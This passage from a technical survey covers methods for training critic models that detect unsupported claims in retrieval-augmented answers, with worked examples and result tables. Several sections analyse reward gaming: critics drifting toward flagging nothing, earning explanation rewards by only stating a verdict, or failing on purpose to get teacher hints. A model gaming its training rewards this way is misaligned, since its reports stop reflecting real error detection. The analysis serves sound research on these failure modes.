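A critic trained on MiniCheck's or FactCG's examples learns to give a verdict, and the self-play critic learns to list spans. A generator that has to repair its answer can use more detail, such as which passage it misread and what that passage contains. SFT can teach a critic to write this kind of feedback, but it needs thousands of written critiques as targets, and writing a critique takes a person longer than marking a span. Two systems from 2025 use language models to write the targets instead. AlignRAG, by Wei and colleagues, produces them by comparing a weak answer with a stronger one. Dong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Critic*, had a large model explain what was wrong with many answers, then sorted the explanations into categories.

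### A weak answer beside a stronger one

AlignRAG addresses a failure that Wei and colleagues call reasoning misalignment, where the generator's reasoning departs from the passages it was given. Its training examples start with passages that vary in relevance (whether they are on the subject), helpfulness (whether they contribute to the answer) and completeness (whether they contain everything the answer needs). Real searches often return passages that are off the subject or cover only part of the question, and each case needs a different critique.

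Two models of very different strength then answer the question. The weak one is Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is small enough to make many mistakes, and the stronger one is Llama-3.1-8B, which is sixteen times as large. The critique of the weak answer is based on how it differs from the stronger one. This is easier than finding fault with the weak answer alone, because errors are most likely where the two answers differ. Here is an invented example using the two Forth Bridge passages.

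| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Who designed the Forth Bridge, and when did it open? |
| Passages | A (it opened in March 1890) and B (Fowler and Baker designed it) |
| Weak answer | Thomas Bouch designed the bridge, which opened in 1890. |
| Stronger answer | John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it, and it opened in March 1890. |
| Critique to learn | The opening year agrees with Passage A. The designer is wrong, because Passage B has John Fowler and Benjamin Baker. Replace the name. |

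Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their critic on 10,000 examples. The loss for one example is the usual SFT loss, summed over the words of the critique (strictly, over tokens, which are words or pieces of words):

loss = −Σ log p(cₜ | q, D, y_weak, y_strong, c₁ … cₜ₋₁)

Here q is the question, D the passages, y_weak and y_strong the two answers, and cₜ the word at position t of the critique.

Training the critic with the stronger answer, y_strong, in its input can keep it from learning to read the passages. It can predict the word "Fowler" by finding the designers in Passage B, but copying the name from y_strong is easier. In use, the critic gets only the question, the passages and the draft, so it has no stronger answer to copy.

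A related system gives some idea of how much such a mismatch hurts performance. In *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation without Taxonomy-based Error Categorization*, Zhang, Peng and Weng (2026) trained a planner that chooses corrective steps for a faulty answer. One version trained with a label, derived from the reference answer, that showed whether the answer was right. The planner doesn't have that label in use, and this version averaged 28.1 on a measure of answer quality. A version trained with a language model's guess at the label, which the planner does have in use, averaged 28.8. Training with the true label first and the guess afterward gave 30.0. The gaps are small, but they suggest that privileged information helps early in training and should be replaced before the end. Dong and colleagues avoid the problem more simply, by leaving the reference answer out of their critic's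 input.

The stronger model's answer can also contain unsupported claims. If the example above had only Passage A, Llama-3.1-8B might well still write "Fowler and Baker" because it learned in training who designed the bridge. A critique based on the contrast would then recommend replacing Bouch with two names that appear in no passage, when it should recommend dropping the claim. How often this happens depends on how closely the stronger model keeps to incomplete passages, and the error rates in RAGTruth suggest that small models are not especially reliable at that.

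Training and use also differ in the kinds of mistakes the critic sees. It is trained on the errors of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but it reviews drafts by generators more than ten times as large. I expect the larger generators to make fewer gross errors and a higher share of subtle ones, which the training examples cover least.

### What the gains in accuracy measure

*Retrieval is Not Enough*, the NeurIPS version of the work, adds AlignRAG-auto, a variant that automatically determines how many rounds of critique and revision to run at test time.

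On datasets outside its training data, the 8-billion-parameter AlignRAG critic beat Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, by 12.1%. It also beat an ordinary 72-billion-parameter critic by 2.2%, which suggests that training can make up for a ninefold difference in size.

Self-Refine is a weak baseline, though. When Dong and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B on seven datasets, the average score fell from 28.7 without revision to 22.2, perhaps partly because models are poor judges of their own mistakes. A method can therefore beat Self-Refine by a wide margin mostly because it harms answers less. The ablation in Wei and colleagues' paper is probably a better guide to what their method adds. In it, the full method raises average accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B by 3.3 points, from 49.6 to 52.9. Even that gain may depend on the setup, because when Xiao and colleagues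 later reran AlignRAG, its answers were less accurate than the base system's on all five datasets.

All of these figures measure the accuracy of the final answer, which does not determine how well the critic detects errors. Suppose 50 of 100 draft answers are right. The total rises to 53 if revisions prompted by one critic correct three answers and spoil none, or if those prompted by another correct twelve and spoil nine. The two critics' recall and false-alarm rates would be very different, and anyone who wanted to use a critic only to warn readers would need to know those rates.

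The measure also rewards some answers that a check for support should reject. *Retrieval is Not Enough* reports that AlignRAG is robust under both informative and noisy retrieval. But if the passages don't contain the answer, a revision that matches the reference answer must draw at least partly on the generator's memory. The measure gives this unsupported answer full credit and gives none to a response that admits the passages lack the answer. Some of AlignRAG's gain under noisy retrieval therefore reflects something other than better support, and accuracy figures alone can't show how much.

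### Four thousand kinds of error

RAG-Critic derives its error categories from wrong answers. Dong and colleagues took questions from the training portions of nine datasets, covering factual questions, long answers, dialogue, fact verification and summarization, and retrieved Wikipedia passages for each question. They then had open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters answer the questions. The paper gives the number of models as 15, but its appendix lists 18. They used many models so that the critic would not learn only one model's error patterns.

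Qwen2.5-72B did most of the labeling, in two steps. It first used the question, the passages, the answer and the reference answer to judge whether the answer was correct and explain any error. It then wrote short labels for the error from that explanation alone, with no fixed list to choose from. This produced more than 20,000 labels. The researchers removed the rare and overlong ones, leaving about 4,000, such as "Answer Scope Mismatch" and "Insufficient Historical Context".

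A clustering program grouped the labels by meaning into 20 clusters, and GPT-4o named each cluster after reading 50 of its labels. Three doctoral students then spent half an hour sorting the clusters into broad types. The result has 19 middle categories and seven broad ones.

| Where the fault lies | Broad categories |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Incomplete information; irrelevant information; erroneous information |
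| Generation | Incomplete response; inaccurate response; off-topic response; overly verbose response |

Only some of these errors are failures of support. The Bouch claim would be an inaccurate response, probably under the middle category "Entity and Concept Confusion". But an incomplete or verbose response may contain no unsupported claims. A response with erroneous information may also be supported, if the generator exactly repeated a faulty passage.

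No error category covers answers that are correct but unsupported by the retrieved evidence. Because the labeler compared each answer with the reference, these answers go into the pool of correct examples, and the critic learns to accept them.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) uses a different taxonomy of errors and provides a separate dataset of faulty answers annotated by type. Because taxonomies differ, a critic's skill at naming error categories is specific to one scheme.

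### Training on verdicts and categories

The critic is a small model, a version of Qwen2.5-3B. For SFT, Dong and colleagues combined the wrong answers with an equal number of correct ones. The input is the question, five passages and the answer. The target is a short structured record with a verdict and, for wrong answers, an analysis of the error and labels at all three levels.

DPO comes next, with two kinds of rejected output for each example. For the Bouch answer, the preferred output is a verdict of "error" with the category "inaccurate response". One rejected output is a verdict of "correct". Pairs like this teach the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is the coarse part of what the paper calls coarse-to-fine training. The other rejected output has the verdict "error" but the labels of a different mistake, such as irrelevant retrieval. These pairs are meant to teach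 the finer distinctions between errors.

The researchers draw the rejected outputs at random from the pools of correct and wrong examples, and I suspect this makes the fine distinctions easier than they look. An output borrowed from another question may come with an analysis of that question, so a critic can learn to reject a paragraph about horse racing when the question is about a bridge, without learning anything about error categories. Rejected outputs that kept the analysis and changed only the labels would be harder to tell apart from the preferred ones. The paper has no ablation that separates DPO from SFT, so it's hard to say how much either part of this stage contributes.

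### A test built by the same labeler

Dong and colleagues tested the critic on their own benchmark, RAG-Error, which has 950 correct answers and 950 wrong ones (50 for each middle category). The table converts their results to recall and false-alarm rate, where an "error" is an answer labeled incorrect. The last column is the paper's own average of the scores on the two halves.

| Critic | Recall | False-alarm rate | Average accuracy |
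|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Critic (3B) | 96.6% | 4.2% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.8% | 20.2% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 22.1% | 78.0% |
| o1-preview | 59.4% | 21.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.7% | 4.8% | 68.9% |
| Claude 3.5 | 89.3% | 53.3% | 68.2% |

The untrained models differ widely in how readily they find fault. Claude 3.5 flagged more than half of the correct answers, while Llama-3.1-70B accepted more than half of the wrong ones, yet their averages are nearly the same. On both counts combined, the trained 3B critic leads the next best model by 16 points, which is too large a gap to be explained by chance with 950 answers in each half.

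The way the benchmark was built can explain much of this result, however. Qwen2.5-72B labeled both the benchmark and the training data, using the same pipeline. It was given the reference answer when labeling but not when tested on the benchmark, where it matched its own earlier labels only 79.8% of the time. The 3B critic was not given the reference answer either, but it had been trained on many of Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts. At least four of the five models that wrote the benchmark's answers are also the same as, or close to, models in the training pool, so the critic had been trained on similar errors.

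The checks on the labels were light. GPT-4o and one doctoral student reviewed them, and the researchers dropped any item that either reviewer thought was wrong. The student spent less than an hour on the review, which leaves less than four seconds per item even if the student looked only at the 950 wrong answers, compared with about 100 seconds for one of MiniCheck's examples. Dropping every disputed item also makes the test easier, because the remaining cases are those on which two strong models agree.

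I have another reason to be skeptical of the 96.2%. A critic that isn't given the reference answer has to find the answer in the passages or know it already. The passages often lack it, and a 3-billion-parameter model doesn't know that much. The critic may be relying on other cues in the answers, such as an admission that the information is missing, or a format that one of the weaker models tends to use. This would be easy to test by running the critic without the passages. If its accuracy barely changed, it would be judging the style of the answers rather than their relation to the evidence.

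Naming the category is harder. The critic's F1 was 65.2 on the seven broad categories and 42.4 on the mid-level ones, against 45.5 and 17.4 for Qwen2.5-72B. (The paper gives the critic's average as 58.3, but the mean of the two figures is 53.8, so two digits were probably swapped.) The other models had only a list of category names, and some of the names are nearly interchangeable, such as "Lack of Specificity" and "Specificity and Precision Errors". Much of the gap must come from the critic's familiarity with how this scheme uses its terms.

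The mix of errors is also artificial. When Dong and colleagues counted the broad error types in answers from two common generators, only one of 1,978 labels was "overly verbose response". The benchmark has 50 examples of that type and 50 of factual inaccuracies.

### From a critique to a correction

RAG-Critic uses the categories to decide how to respond to an error. If the verdict is "correct", the system keeps the answer. Otherwise, a planning model reads the question, the passages, the answer, the critique and a table of suggested remedies for each broad category. For example, the suggested remedy for incomplete information is to rewrite the query and retrieve more passages, and the one for an inaccurate response is to rework the reasoning or explain the passages. The planner then writes a short Python program using five functions, which retrieve passages, rewrite the query, break it into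 smaller questions, explain or summarize a passage, and generate an answer. The system runs the program and returns the new answer.

One example in the paper asks who has trained the most Melbourne Cup winners. The retrieved passages covered several trainers and horses but did not give each trainer's number of wins, so the critic judged the first answer wrong. The planner's program made the query more specific, retrieved five new passages, summarized them and generated a new answer. The new answer was Bart Cummings, with 12 wins to Etienne de Mestre's 5.

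The critic does less well in a second case, which asks who married the director of the film *Eden and After*. The search returned passages about other films, and the generator replied that no information was available about the film or the director's spouse. That reply accurately describes the passages, so a check for support would find little wrong with it. The critic judged it an error, which is defensible if the aim is a correct answer, since the next step is another search. But the critic explained that the generator might have relied on inaccurate external information, and its labels included "External Knowledge Misuse". The generator had used no external knowledge, so the verdict was usable but the reason given for it was false. The printed final answer is "Bart Cummings", apparently copied by mistake from the Melbourne Cup case, so the example doesn't show whether the correction worked.

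Dong and colleagues tested the full system with four generators across seven datasets, and it improved the answers from all four. They scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer and is separate from the F1 used to score a critic's flags. The average rose from 28.7 to 34.0 with Llama-3.1-8B and by 2.8 to 3.8 points with the other three generators. A second round of critique and correction added little, and on one dataset it slightly lowered the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

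The gains were uneven across datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA rose by 16 points, while the other six datasets gained 3.6 on average. An ablation on three datasets helps explain this. The table compares the ablation results with the scores without correction.

| Word overlap with the reference, Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 38.3 | 55.3 | 35.2 |
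| Correction without the critic | 37.0 | 56.5 | 47.0 |
| Correction with the critic | 42.0 | 60.1 | 51.2 |

On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, nearly 12 of the 16 points gained remain without the critic, so most of the gain seems to come from planning and further retrieval. On Natural Questions, a set of simpler factual questions, the entire gain depends on the critic, and correction without it is slightly worse than leaving the answers unchanged. These results are reasonable evidence from outside the RAG-Error benchmark that the critic is useful.

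The evidence is still noisy. Dong and colleagues sampled only 100 test questions from each dataset, because some of the rival methods need many model calls per question. On HotpotQA, removing the critic entirely lowered the score by 4.2 points, and so did removing only the error categories, which three students had drawn up in half an hour. I doubt the two are equally important, and differences of this size may reflect the sample more than the system.

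The same experiment offers a rough check on the critic's 96.6% recall. Before correction, 77 of Llama-3.1-8B's 100 answers on Natural Questions did not exactly match the reference. If all 77 were wrong, a critic with that recall would flag about 74 of them, yet only four more answers matched after correction. Exact match counts many good answers as wrong, so the true number of errors was lower than 77. Even so, either the critic catches far fewer errors here than on its own benchmark, or the system can rarely fix the errors the critic catches. The second seems likely to explain much of this result, since further retrieval from the same copy of Wikipedia will often fail in the same way.

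The critic needs only one call to a 3B model per answer, while MetaRAG, an earlier system with a similar aim, makes three calls to a 70B model and averaged 30.6 on the same seven datasets. However, the planner in the paper's cost comparison is also a 70B model.

### Correcting answers without naming the error

An error category is useful only if it is right, and the middle categories, with an F1 of 42.4, are often wrong. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the question is which act governs banking companies in India. The first response fails to identify the right act, although it is among the retrieved passages. With the correct categories, the plan is to generate the answer again. With mistaken categories that put the fault in retrieval, the plan is to rewrite the query and search again before generating an answer, which adds two steps and may replace good passages with worse ones.

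Their system, RePAIR, doesn't use error categories. Its planner takes the question, the passages, the answer and a rough verdict on whether the answer is right, and produces a sequence of repair steps. To train the planner, Zhang and colleagues run several plans for the same faulty answer and score each plan by the word overlap between the resulting answer and the reference. They then use pairs of better and worse plans as the preferred and rejected outputs for DPO. Nobody has to label the type of error, because the plans are scored on how well they repair the answer.

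| Word overlap with the reference | Natural Questions | Wizard of Wikipedia | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 38.3 | 10.2 | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| RAG-Critic | 42.0 | 11.6 | 33.1 | 28.9 |
| RePAIR | 40.3 | 15.3 | 34.5 | 30.0 |

RePAIR leads by 1.1 points on average, though RAG-Critic leads on Natural Questions. I wouldn't put much weight on the ranking, because the two systems may have answered different samples of questions, which could easily produce a one-point gap. The scores in the upper two rows are identical to those Dong and colleagues published, so they were probably copied from that paper, which used 100 questions per dataset. RePAIR's own test set seems to have been larger. In one count of its planner's actions, there are 1,563 retrievals for 2WikiMultiHopQA alone, which would be more than fifteen per question if there were only 100 questions.

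By the same count, the planner retrieves far less often without the categories, 491 times instead of 1,563 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 138 times instead of 310 on Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues also describe this as a comparison of the planner before and after training, so some of the saving may come from training itself. The evidence better supports the more cautious conclusion that a system can do about as well without the categories. However, RePAIR keeps the verdict, and Zhang and colleagues still think critics are useful for roughly judging whether an answer is right.

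## Rewarding correct verdicts, exact error locations and useful explanations

Reinforcement learning can train a critic on any output that a program can score, much as RePAIR scores its repair plans. Verdicts are easy to score because they either match the label or don't. Locations are harder because a flagged span may cover only part of the error, and explanations are hardest because two good explanations of the same error may share few words. FaithLens (Si et al., December 2025) is a critic trained with rewards for its verdicts and explanations. Three other systems reward the location.

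### Writing and filtering the explanations

FaithLens uses the 52,268 examples that Lei and colleagues assembled for FactCG. Each has a document, a claim and a label, but no explanation. Si and colleagues set aside the 16,714 multi-hop examples for reinforcement learning and use the other 35,554, which are entailment examples and MiniCheck's synthetic ones, for supervised fine-tuning. They give DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a much larger model, each document and claim without the label, and it generates its reasoning, a short explanation for a human reader, and a verdict. They then use three filters to choose which of these examples to keep.

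| Filter | Examples removed | Examples left |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | 35,554 |
| The verdict matches the label | 14,258 | 21,296 |
| The explanation makes the label more likely | 4,363 | 16,933 |
| The example helps with varied other examples | 5,004 | 11,929 |

The first filter removes the 40% of examples where a strong model disagrees with the label. Some of those labels are probably wrong, since hand checks of MiniCheck's data found errors in about a fifth of it. Others are correct, but the claims are difficult to judge. The filter can't distinguish between them, and Si and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave too many easy examples.

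The second filter uses perplexity, which for a single token is 1 divided by the probability that a model gives it. The model here is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which will later become the critic. An example stays if

PPL(label | document, claim, reasoning, explanation) < PPL(label | document, claim, reasoning)

Suppose the model gives the right label a probability of 0.80 after reading the reasoning, which gives a perplexity of 1.25. If adding the explanation raises the probability to 0.95, the perplexity drops to 1.05 and the example is kept. If it lowers the probability to 0.75, the perplexity rises to 1.33 and the example is discarded.

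The third filter sorts the document-claim pairs into ten clusters by meaning and uses the most central example of each as a probe. It then places each candidate example in the prompt before each probe, and keeps candidates that lower the perplexity of the correct label on at least five probes. This is meant to prevent the training set from consisting mostly of one kind of task or error.

SFT then trains the critic to write the reasoning, the explanation and the verdict, in that order. The reasoning makes the critic slower but improves its performance. Before any reinforcement learning, a critic trained to write all three parts had an average macro F1 of 82.6 over twelve datasets, compared with 75.8 for one trained without the reasoning.

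### A weaker model as the reader

In the GRPO stage, the critic writes seven outputs for each claim. The reward for an output is the sum of three parts, each worth 0 or 1.

reward = correct verdict + useful explanation + correct format

To score the explanation, Si and colleagues give it to a "novice", an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with the document and the claim but not the critic's reasoning. The explanation earns a point if the novice gives the right label.

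The reward for useful explanations can teach the critic even when all its verdicts are right and the verdict reward gives no signal. Suppose all four outputs in a group correctly reject the claim that Thomas Bouch designed the Forth Bridge. Three of the explanations quote the designers' names from Passage B, but the fourth is so vague that the novice accepts the claim. The rewards are 3, 3, 3 and 2, and the vague output gets an advantage of −1.73.

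Si and colleagues removed parts of the training one at a time. In the table, the verdict score is the average macro F1, and the explanation score is a grade from GPT-4.1, converted to a percentage.

| Version | Verdicts | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 56.3 | 71.9 |
| SFT on all 52,268 labels, no explanations | 79.1 | – |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| Without SFT | 83.4 | 88.1 |
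| Without any filter | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| Without the label filter | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| Without the explanation filter | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| Without the diversity filter | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Without the explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |

The filters matter more than either training stage. A critic trained without SFT scored 83.4 on verdicts, while one trained with SFT on the unfiltered examples scored 81.2, so imitating poor examples lowered the score.

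The explanation reward adds 5.7 points to the explanation score but only 0.7 to the verdict score, and the 0.7 may be noise. When Si and colleagues removed the explanation reward, the verdict score rose from 86.8 to 90.2 on RAGTruth but fell from 87.2 to 82.1 on summaries of city council meetings. Each dataset has only about a hundred test examples, so changes of this size come from a handful of them.

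GPT-4.1 graded the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness. FaithLens averaged 90.4, above GPT-4o (84.1) and below GPT-5.2 (94.4). It also averaged 90.4 when GPT-5-mini was the grader. Three students compared 120 of its explanations with GPT-4o's. They preferred FaithLens for informativeness (47% of cases to 12%) and helpfulness (43% to 13%), but GPT-4o for readability (23% to 15%), and the remaining cases were ties.

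The grading instructions favor detail, "even beyond what is strictly needed to justify the conclusion", so some of FaithLens's advantage may come from length. In one of the paper's examples, the claim being checked is that two American laws, the Lanham Act and the FTC Act, prohibit deceptive advertising. OpenAI's o1 pointed out in two sentences that the document never mentions the Lanham Act. FaithLens made the same point in a long paragraph that also listed several other laws. GPT-4.1 also graded only the explanations of correct verdicts, so the grades don't cover clear, detailed explanations of wrong verdicts, which could mislead a reader more than vague ones.

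### Explanations that only announce the verdict

The critic could earn the explanation point without explaining anything. If it writes "The document does not support this claim", a novice that trusts it will answer "no" and be right. The novice's prompt includes an instruction to use the explanation for help, and Si and colleagues describe no step that hides the verdict from the novice. An explanation that only states the verdict can therefore earn the same full reward of 3 as a careful account of the evidence. The perplexity filter has the same weakness, because stating the verdict also makes the right label more likely.

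Two other parts of the training discourage explanations that only announce the verdict. The critic starts from SFT on explanations that cite the document, and GRPO lightly penalizes drifting from that starting point. The results also suggest that the explanations didn't shrink to bare verdicts. If the novice had just copied announced verdicts, the explanation reward would have duplicated the verdict reward, and adding it would probably not have raised the explanation score by 5.7 points. The explanations in the paper state the verdict but also quote evidence.

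Si and colleagues tested other ways of scoring the explanation, which bear on the question indirectly.

| How an explanation earns its point | Verdicts | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B gives the right label (FaithLens) | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B finds the right label more likely | 83.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B gives the right label | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think gives the right label | 85.9 | 86.5 |
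| No explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |

The strong reader, DeepSeek, was the least useful, probably because it can find the right label from the document even when the explanation is bad. The novice has this problem to a lesser degree, since it gets many easy claims right on its own. None of these variants shows whether an explanation helps the reader by giving evidence or just by stating the verdict. A direct test would be to delete every sentence that gives the verdict and check whether the novice still reaches the right label.

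The reward also doesn't check whether the reasons are true. An explanation that wrongly credits the Forth Bridge to a third engineer would still lead the novice to reject Bouch, unless the novice checked the explanation against Passage B. RAG-Critic made the same kind of mistake in its film example.

### Scoring the location of an error

A reward for location needs reliable spans to compare with, which is why Hallucination Self-Play rewards only the verdict. RAGTruth has spans marked by people, and Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, use them to train a critic called RL4HS. Its reward is span F1, which measures the overlap between the flagged text and the true error. The official measure counts characters, but words are easier to follow by hand. Suppose an answer about the Forth Bridge ends with these two sentences:

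> Thomas Bouch designed it at his Edinburgh office. It crosses the Firth of Forth.

The first sentence, which has eight words, is unsupported, and Passage B supports the second. The critic flags twelve words, from "designed" to "Forth". This span omits the name and includes words from the second sentence, so only six of the flagged words belong to the error.

- Precision is 6 / 12 = 0.50.
- Recall is 6 / 8 = 0.75.
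- Span F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / (0.50 + 0.75) = 0.60.

A critic that flags everything can get a high F1 when each answer or claim counts as one item, but its span F1 is low. Yamada and Arase (2026) found in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* that only 4.1% of the characters in RAGTruth's test answers for question answering and summarization are unsupported. Flagging every character would therefore give a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.041, for a span F1 of about 0.08.

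Reinforcement learning can only reinforce good outputs that the model already produces sometimes, so Su and colleagues first had Qwen2.5-7B check each answer many times and kept the attempt with the best span F1. Reasoning before the verdict made no difference with a single attempt, but it made the best of many attempts much better. Finding the best attempt requires the true spans, so this doesn't help users directly, but it gives GRPO good outputs to reinforce. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO alone, because RAGTruth has no written reasoning for SFT.

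### Why the critic learns to stay silent

Span F1 is undefined when an answer has no errors and the critic flags nothing, so Su and colleagues set the reward to 1 in that case. If the critic flags anything in a clean answer, it gets 0. On a faulty answer, the reward is the span F1, or 0 if the critic flags nothing. A full reward is much easier to earn on a clean answer, where an empty list is enough, than on a faulty one, where the critic has to find the exact words that are wrong.

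An invented example shows how GRPO turns this into a bias. The critic samples four outputs for a clean answer and four for a faulty one. In each group, two outputs flag nothing and two flag something. On the faulty answer, one flag has the span F1 of 0.6 from above and the other marks the wrong words. The last column shows the advantages with those for the clean answer halved.

| Answer | Output | Reward | Advantage | After the correction |
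|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Flags nothing (two outputs) | 1 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| Clean | Flags something (two outputs) | 0 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Faulty | Flags nothing (two outputs) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Faulty | Flags the wrong words | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Faulty | Flags most of the error | 0.6 | +1.73 | +1.73 |

Averaged over both answers, the outputs that flag nothing have an advantage of +0.21, and the outputs that flag something have −0.21. Training therefore pushes the critic toward flagging nothing, even though half of the answers contain an error. Su and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored the outputs of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on all three RAGTruth tasks. During training with plain GRPO, precision stayed high while recall gradually fell. They had balanced clean and faulty answers, so the fall in recall wasn't due to a shortage of faulty examples.

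Reducing the reward for silence on clean answers does not correct the imbalance, because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group. If the reward is 0.5 instead of 1, the clean group's rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. Su and colleagues instead multiply the advantages on clean answers by 0.5 after GRPO has computed them, a method they call class-aware policy optimization (CAPO). In the example, this brings the averages to −0.04 for silence and +0.04 for flagging, which is close to balance. They chose 0.5 based on results on a validation set.

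| Method, averaged over the three RAGTruth tasks | Recall | Precision | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 7B | 47.0 | 54.1 | 50.1 |
| GRPO, 7B | 47.3 | 64.9 | 54.2 |
| CAPO, 7B | 51.2 | 62.9 | 55.9 |
| SFT, 14B | 53.8 | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| CAPO, 14B | 56.1 | 61.3 | 58.3 |

The span reward improved the critic more than the correction did. Plain GRPO ended with about the same recall as SFT, so its bias toward reporting no errors limited recall but didn't make the critic useless. CAPO's clearest gain was on the business descriptions, where span F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4. Most answers in that task contain an error, so a bias toward reporting none does the most harm there. On question answering, span F1 rose from 55.0 to 56.4, but the standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points for CAPO, so that difference is not meaningful.

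The researchers also tried Dr.GRPO, a variant that leaves out the standardization, so a smaller reward on clean answers does have an effect. Reducing that reward from 1 to 0.1 raised recall from 45.8 to 52.3 and lowered precision from 64.1 to 53.6. (These figures are from the table by Su and colleagues, though they describe the effect as going in the opposite direction.) The best setting, a reward of 0.5, had a span F1 of 54.7, slightly better than plain GRPO and 1.2 points below CAPO.

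Some of the bias comes from a mismatch between the reward and the final score. The reward is calculated separately for each answer, so the critic gets as much for passing a clean answer as for locating an error perfectly. The reported span F1 pools characters from all answers in a task, and a correctly passed clean answer adds nothing to it. Yamada and Arase avoid the problem differently, with a small detector trained without reinforcement learning. It gives each word a confidence score, and users can adjust the threshold after training to favor recall or precision. For question answering, its recall was 82.7% and its precision was 40.9%.

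A span reward also doesn't check the critic's reasoning. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, an article states that a restaurant offers catering, which its business record doesn't list. The untrained model wrongly found catering in the record and flagged nothing. The trained critic flagged "catering services", and the researchers call its reasoning genuine and faithful. But the reasoning mostly repeats that the phrase "seems inconsistent" and might be a typographical error, without going through what the record contains. In *RLSeek*, an error analysis by Huang, Wen and colleagues found that wrong predictions by reasoning-based span detectors are strongly associated with reasoning that isn't explicitly tied to the source.

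### Guiding questions over several turns

Span rewards also have difficulty with hard examples, because the critic learns nothing from an example under GRPO when none of its sampled outputs overlaps the error. In Socratic Guided Policy Optimization (*SOPO*), Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026; not the group behind RAG-Critic) let a teacher model step in when the critic is stuck.

1. The critic, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reads the passages and the answer, reasons in numbered steps and lists the unsupported spans.
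2. If its span F1 is below 0.6, the teacher responds with a probability of 60%. The teacher is an 80-billion-parameter model that can see the true spans but has instructions not to reveal them.
3. The teacher identifies the first wrong step and asks a question about it. For the Bouch claim, it might write: "In Step 2 you accepted the designer's name without checking it. Whom does Passage B credit with the design?"
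4. The critic tries again, for up to six turns in all.

The critic could exploit this arrangement by failing on purpose to get a hint. To discourage this, the reward averages span F1 over all turns and falls by a further 20% for each turn after the first. A critic that scores 0.2, gets a hint and then scores 1.0 averages 0.6, which the penalty reduces to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. An honest first attempt that scores 0.5 earns more. In practice, the critic took 1.57 turns on average. After training, it works alone in a single turn.

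All the critics in the main comparison started from the same SFT checkpoint. Over ten test runs on RAGTruth, SOPO averaged a span F1 of 63.3, compared with 59.7 for CAPO and 59.5 for plain GRPO. The 95% interval for its lead over CAPO is 1.5 to 5.8 points. This interval covers variation between test runs and test examples, but not between training runs, because each method was trained only once. For whole-answer verdicts, SOPO's lead was 1.6 points. It shrank to 0.7, with an interval that includes zero, when Dong, Bai and colleagues stopped SOPO early to match GRPO's computing budget. The span lead remained after early stopping, so the guidance seems to help more with locating errors than with detecting that an answer contains one.

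They also varied what the teacher writes.

| Feedback during training | Span F1 |
|---|---|
| Analysis and a guiding question | 63.3 |
| Guiding question only | 62.3 |
| Analysis and guidance that may reveal the answer | 61.7 |
| A short instruction ("Please check the numbers again") | 60.8 |
| No feedback (plain GRPO) | 60.2 |
| Analysis only | 59.5 |

The question seems to account for most of the difference in scores, though neighboring rows are close enough that a second training run might reorder them. Revealing the answer raised rewards early in training but lowered test scores. AlignRAG risks the same result by showing its critic the stronger answer.

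The teacher is also much less useful when the critic learns by imitating its text. The same 80B model wrote reasoning for 10,000 examples with access to the true spans. Training the critic on that reasoning with SFT gave a span F1 of only 50.1, more than nine points below plain GRPO, which uses no teacher.

CAPO scales advantages after GRPO has computed them. Dong, Bai and colleagues argue that the advantages in a group then no longer average zero, which can make training unstable. This objection holds when the scaling factor differs between outputs in the same group, as it does with SOPO's penalty for extra turns, and SOPO did become unstable when they applied that penalty after standardization. But CAPO multiplies the advantages of all outputs for a clean answer by the same 0.5, so their average stays zero. A better reason to doubt CAPO is that it added almost nothing to span F1 in their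 experiments. It did shift the balance as intended, raising recall from 55.1 to 58.7 and lowering precision from 66.4 to 62.2 in the main test.

### Rewarding the span only when the verdict is right

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines the verdict and the location in one reward. An output in an invalid format gets 0. A valid output gets 1, plus its span F1 if the verdict on the whole answer is right. The critic that flagged twelve words in the Forth Bridge answer would get 1.6. A critic that correctly rejects the answer but flags only the wrong words gets 1, the same as a critic that wrongly accepts it.

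The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RAGTruth's question answering and summarization tasks, leaving out the business descriptions to see how well the training carried over. They compared four versions by span F1.

| Version | Summarization | Question answering | Business descriptions (untrained) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 41.43 | 34.00 | 38.08 | 37.33 |
| SFT | 45.94 | 61.26 | 30.13 | 44.58 |
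| Reward for the verdict only | 48.53 | 48.74 | 39.31 | 44.43 |
| Reward for the verdict and span | 52.10 | 53.63 | 47.26 | 50.38 |

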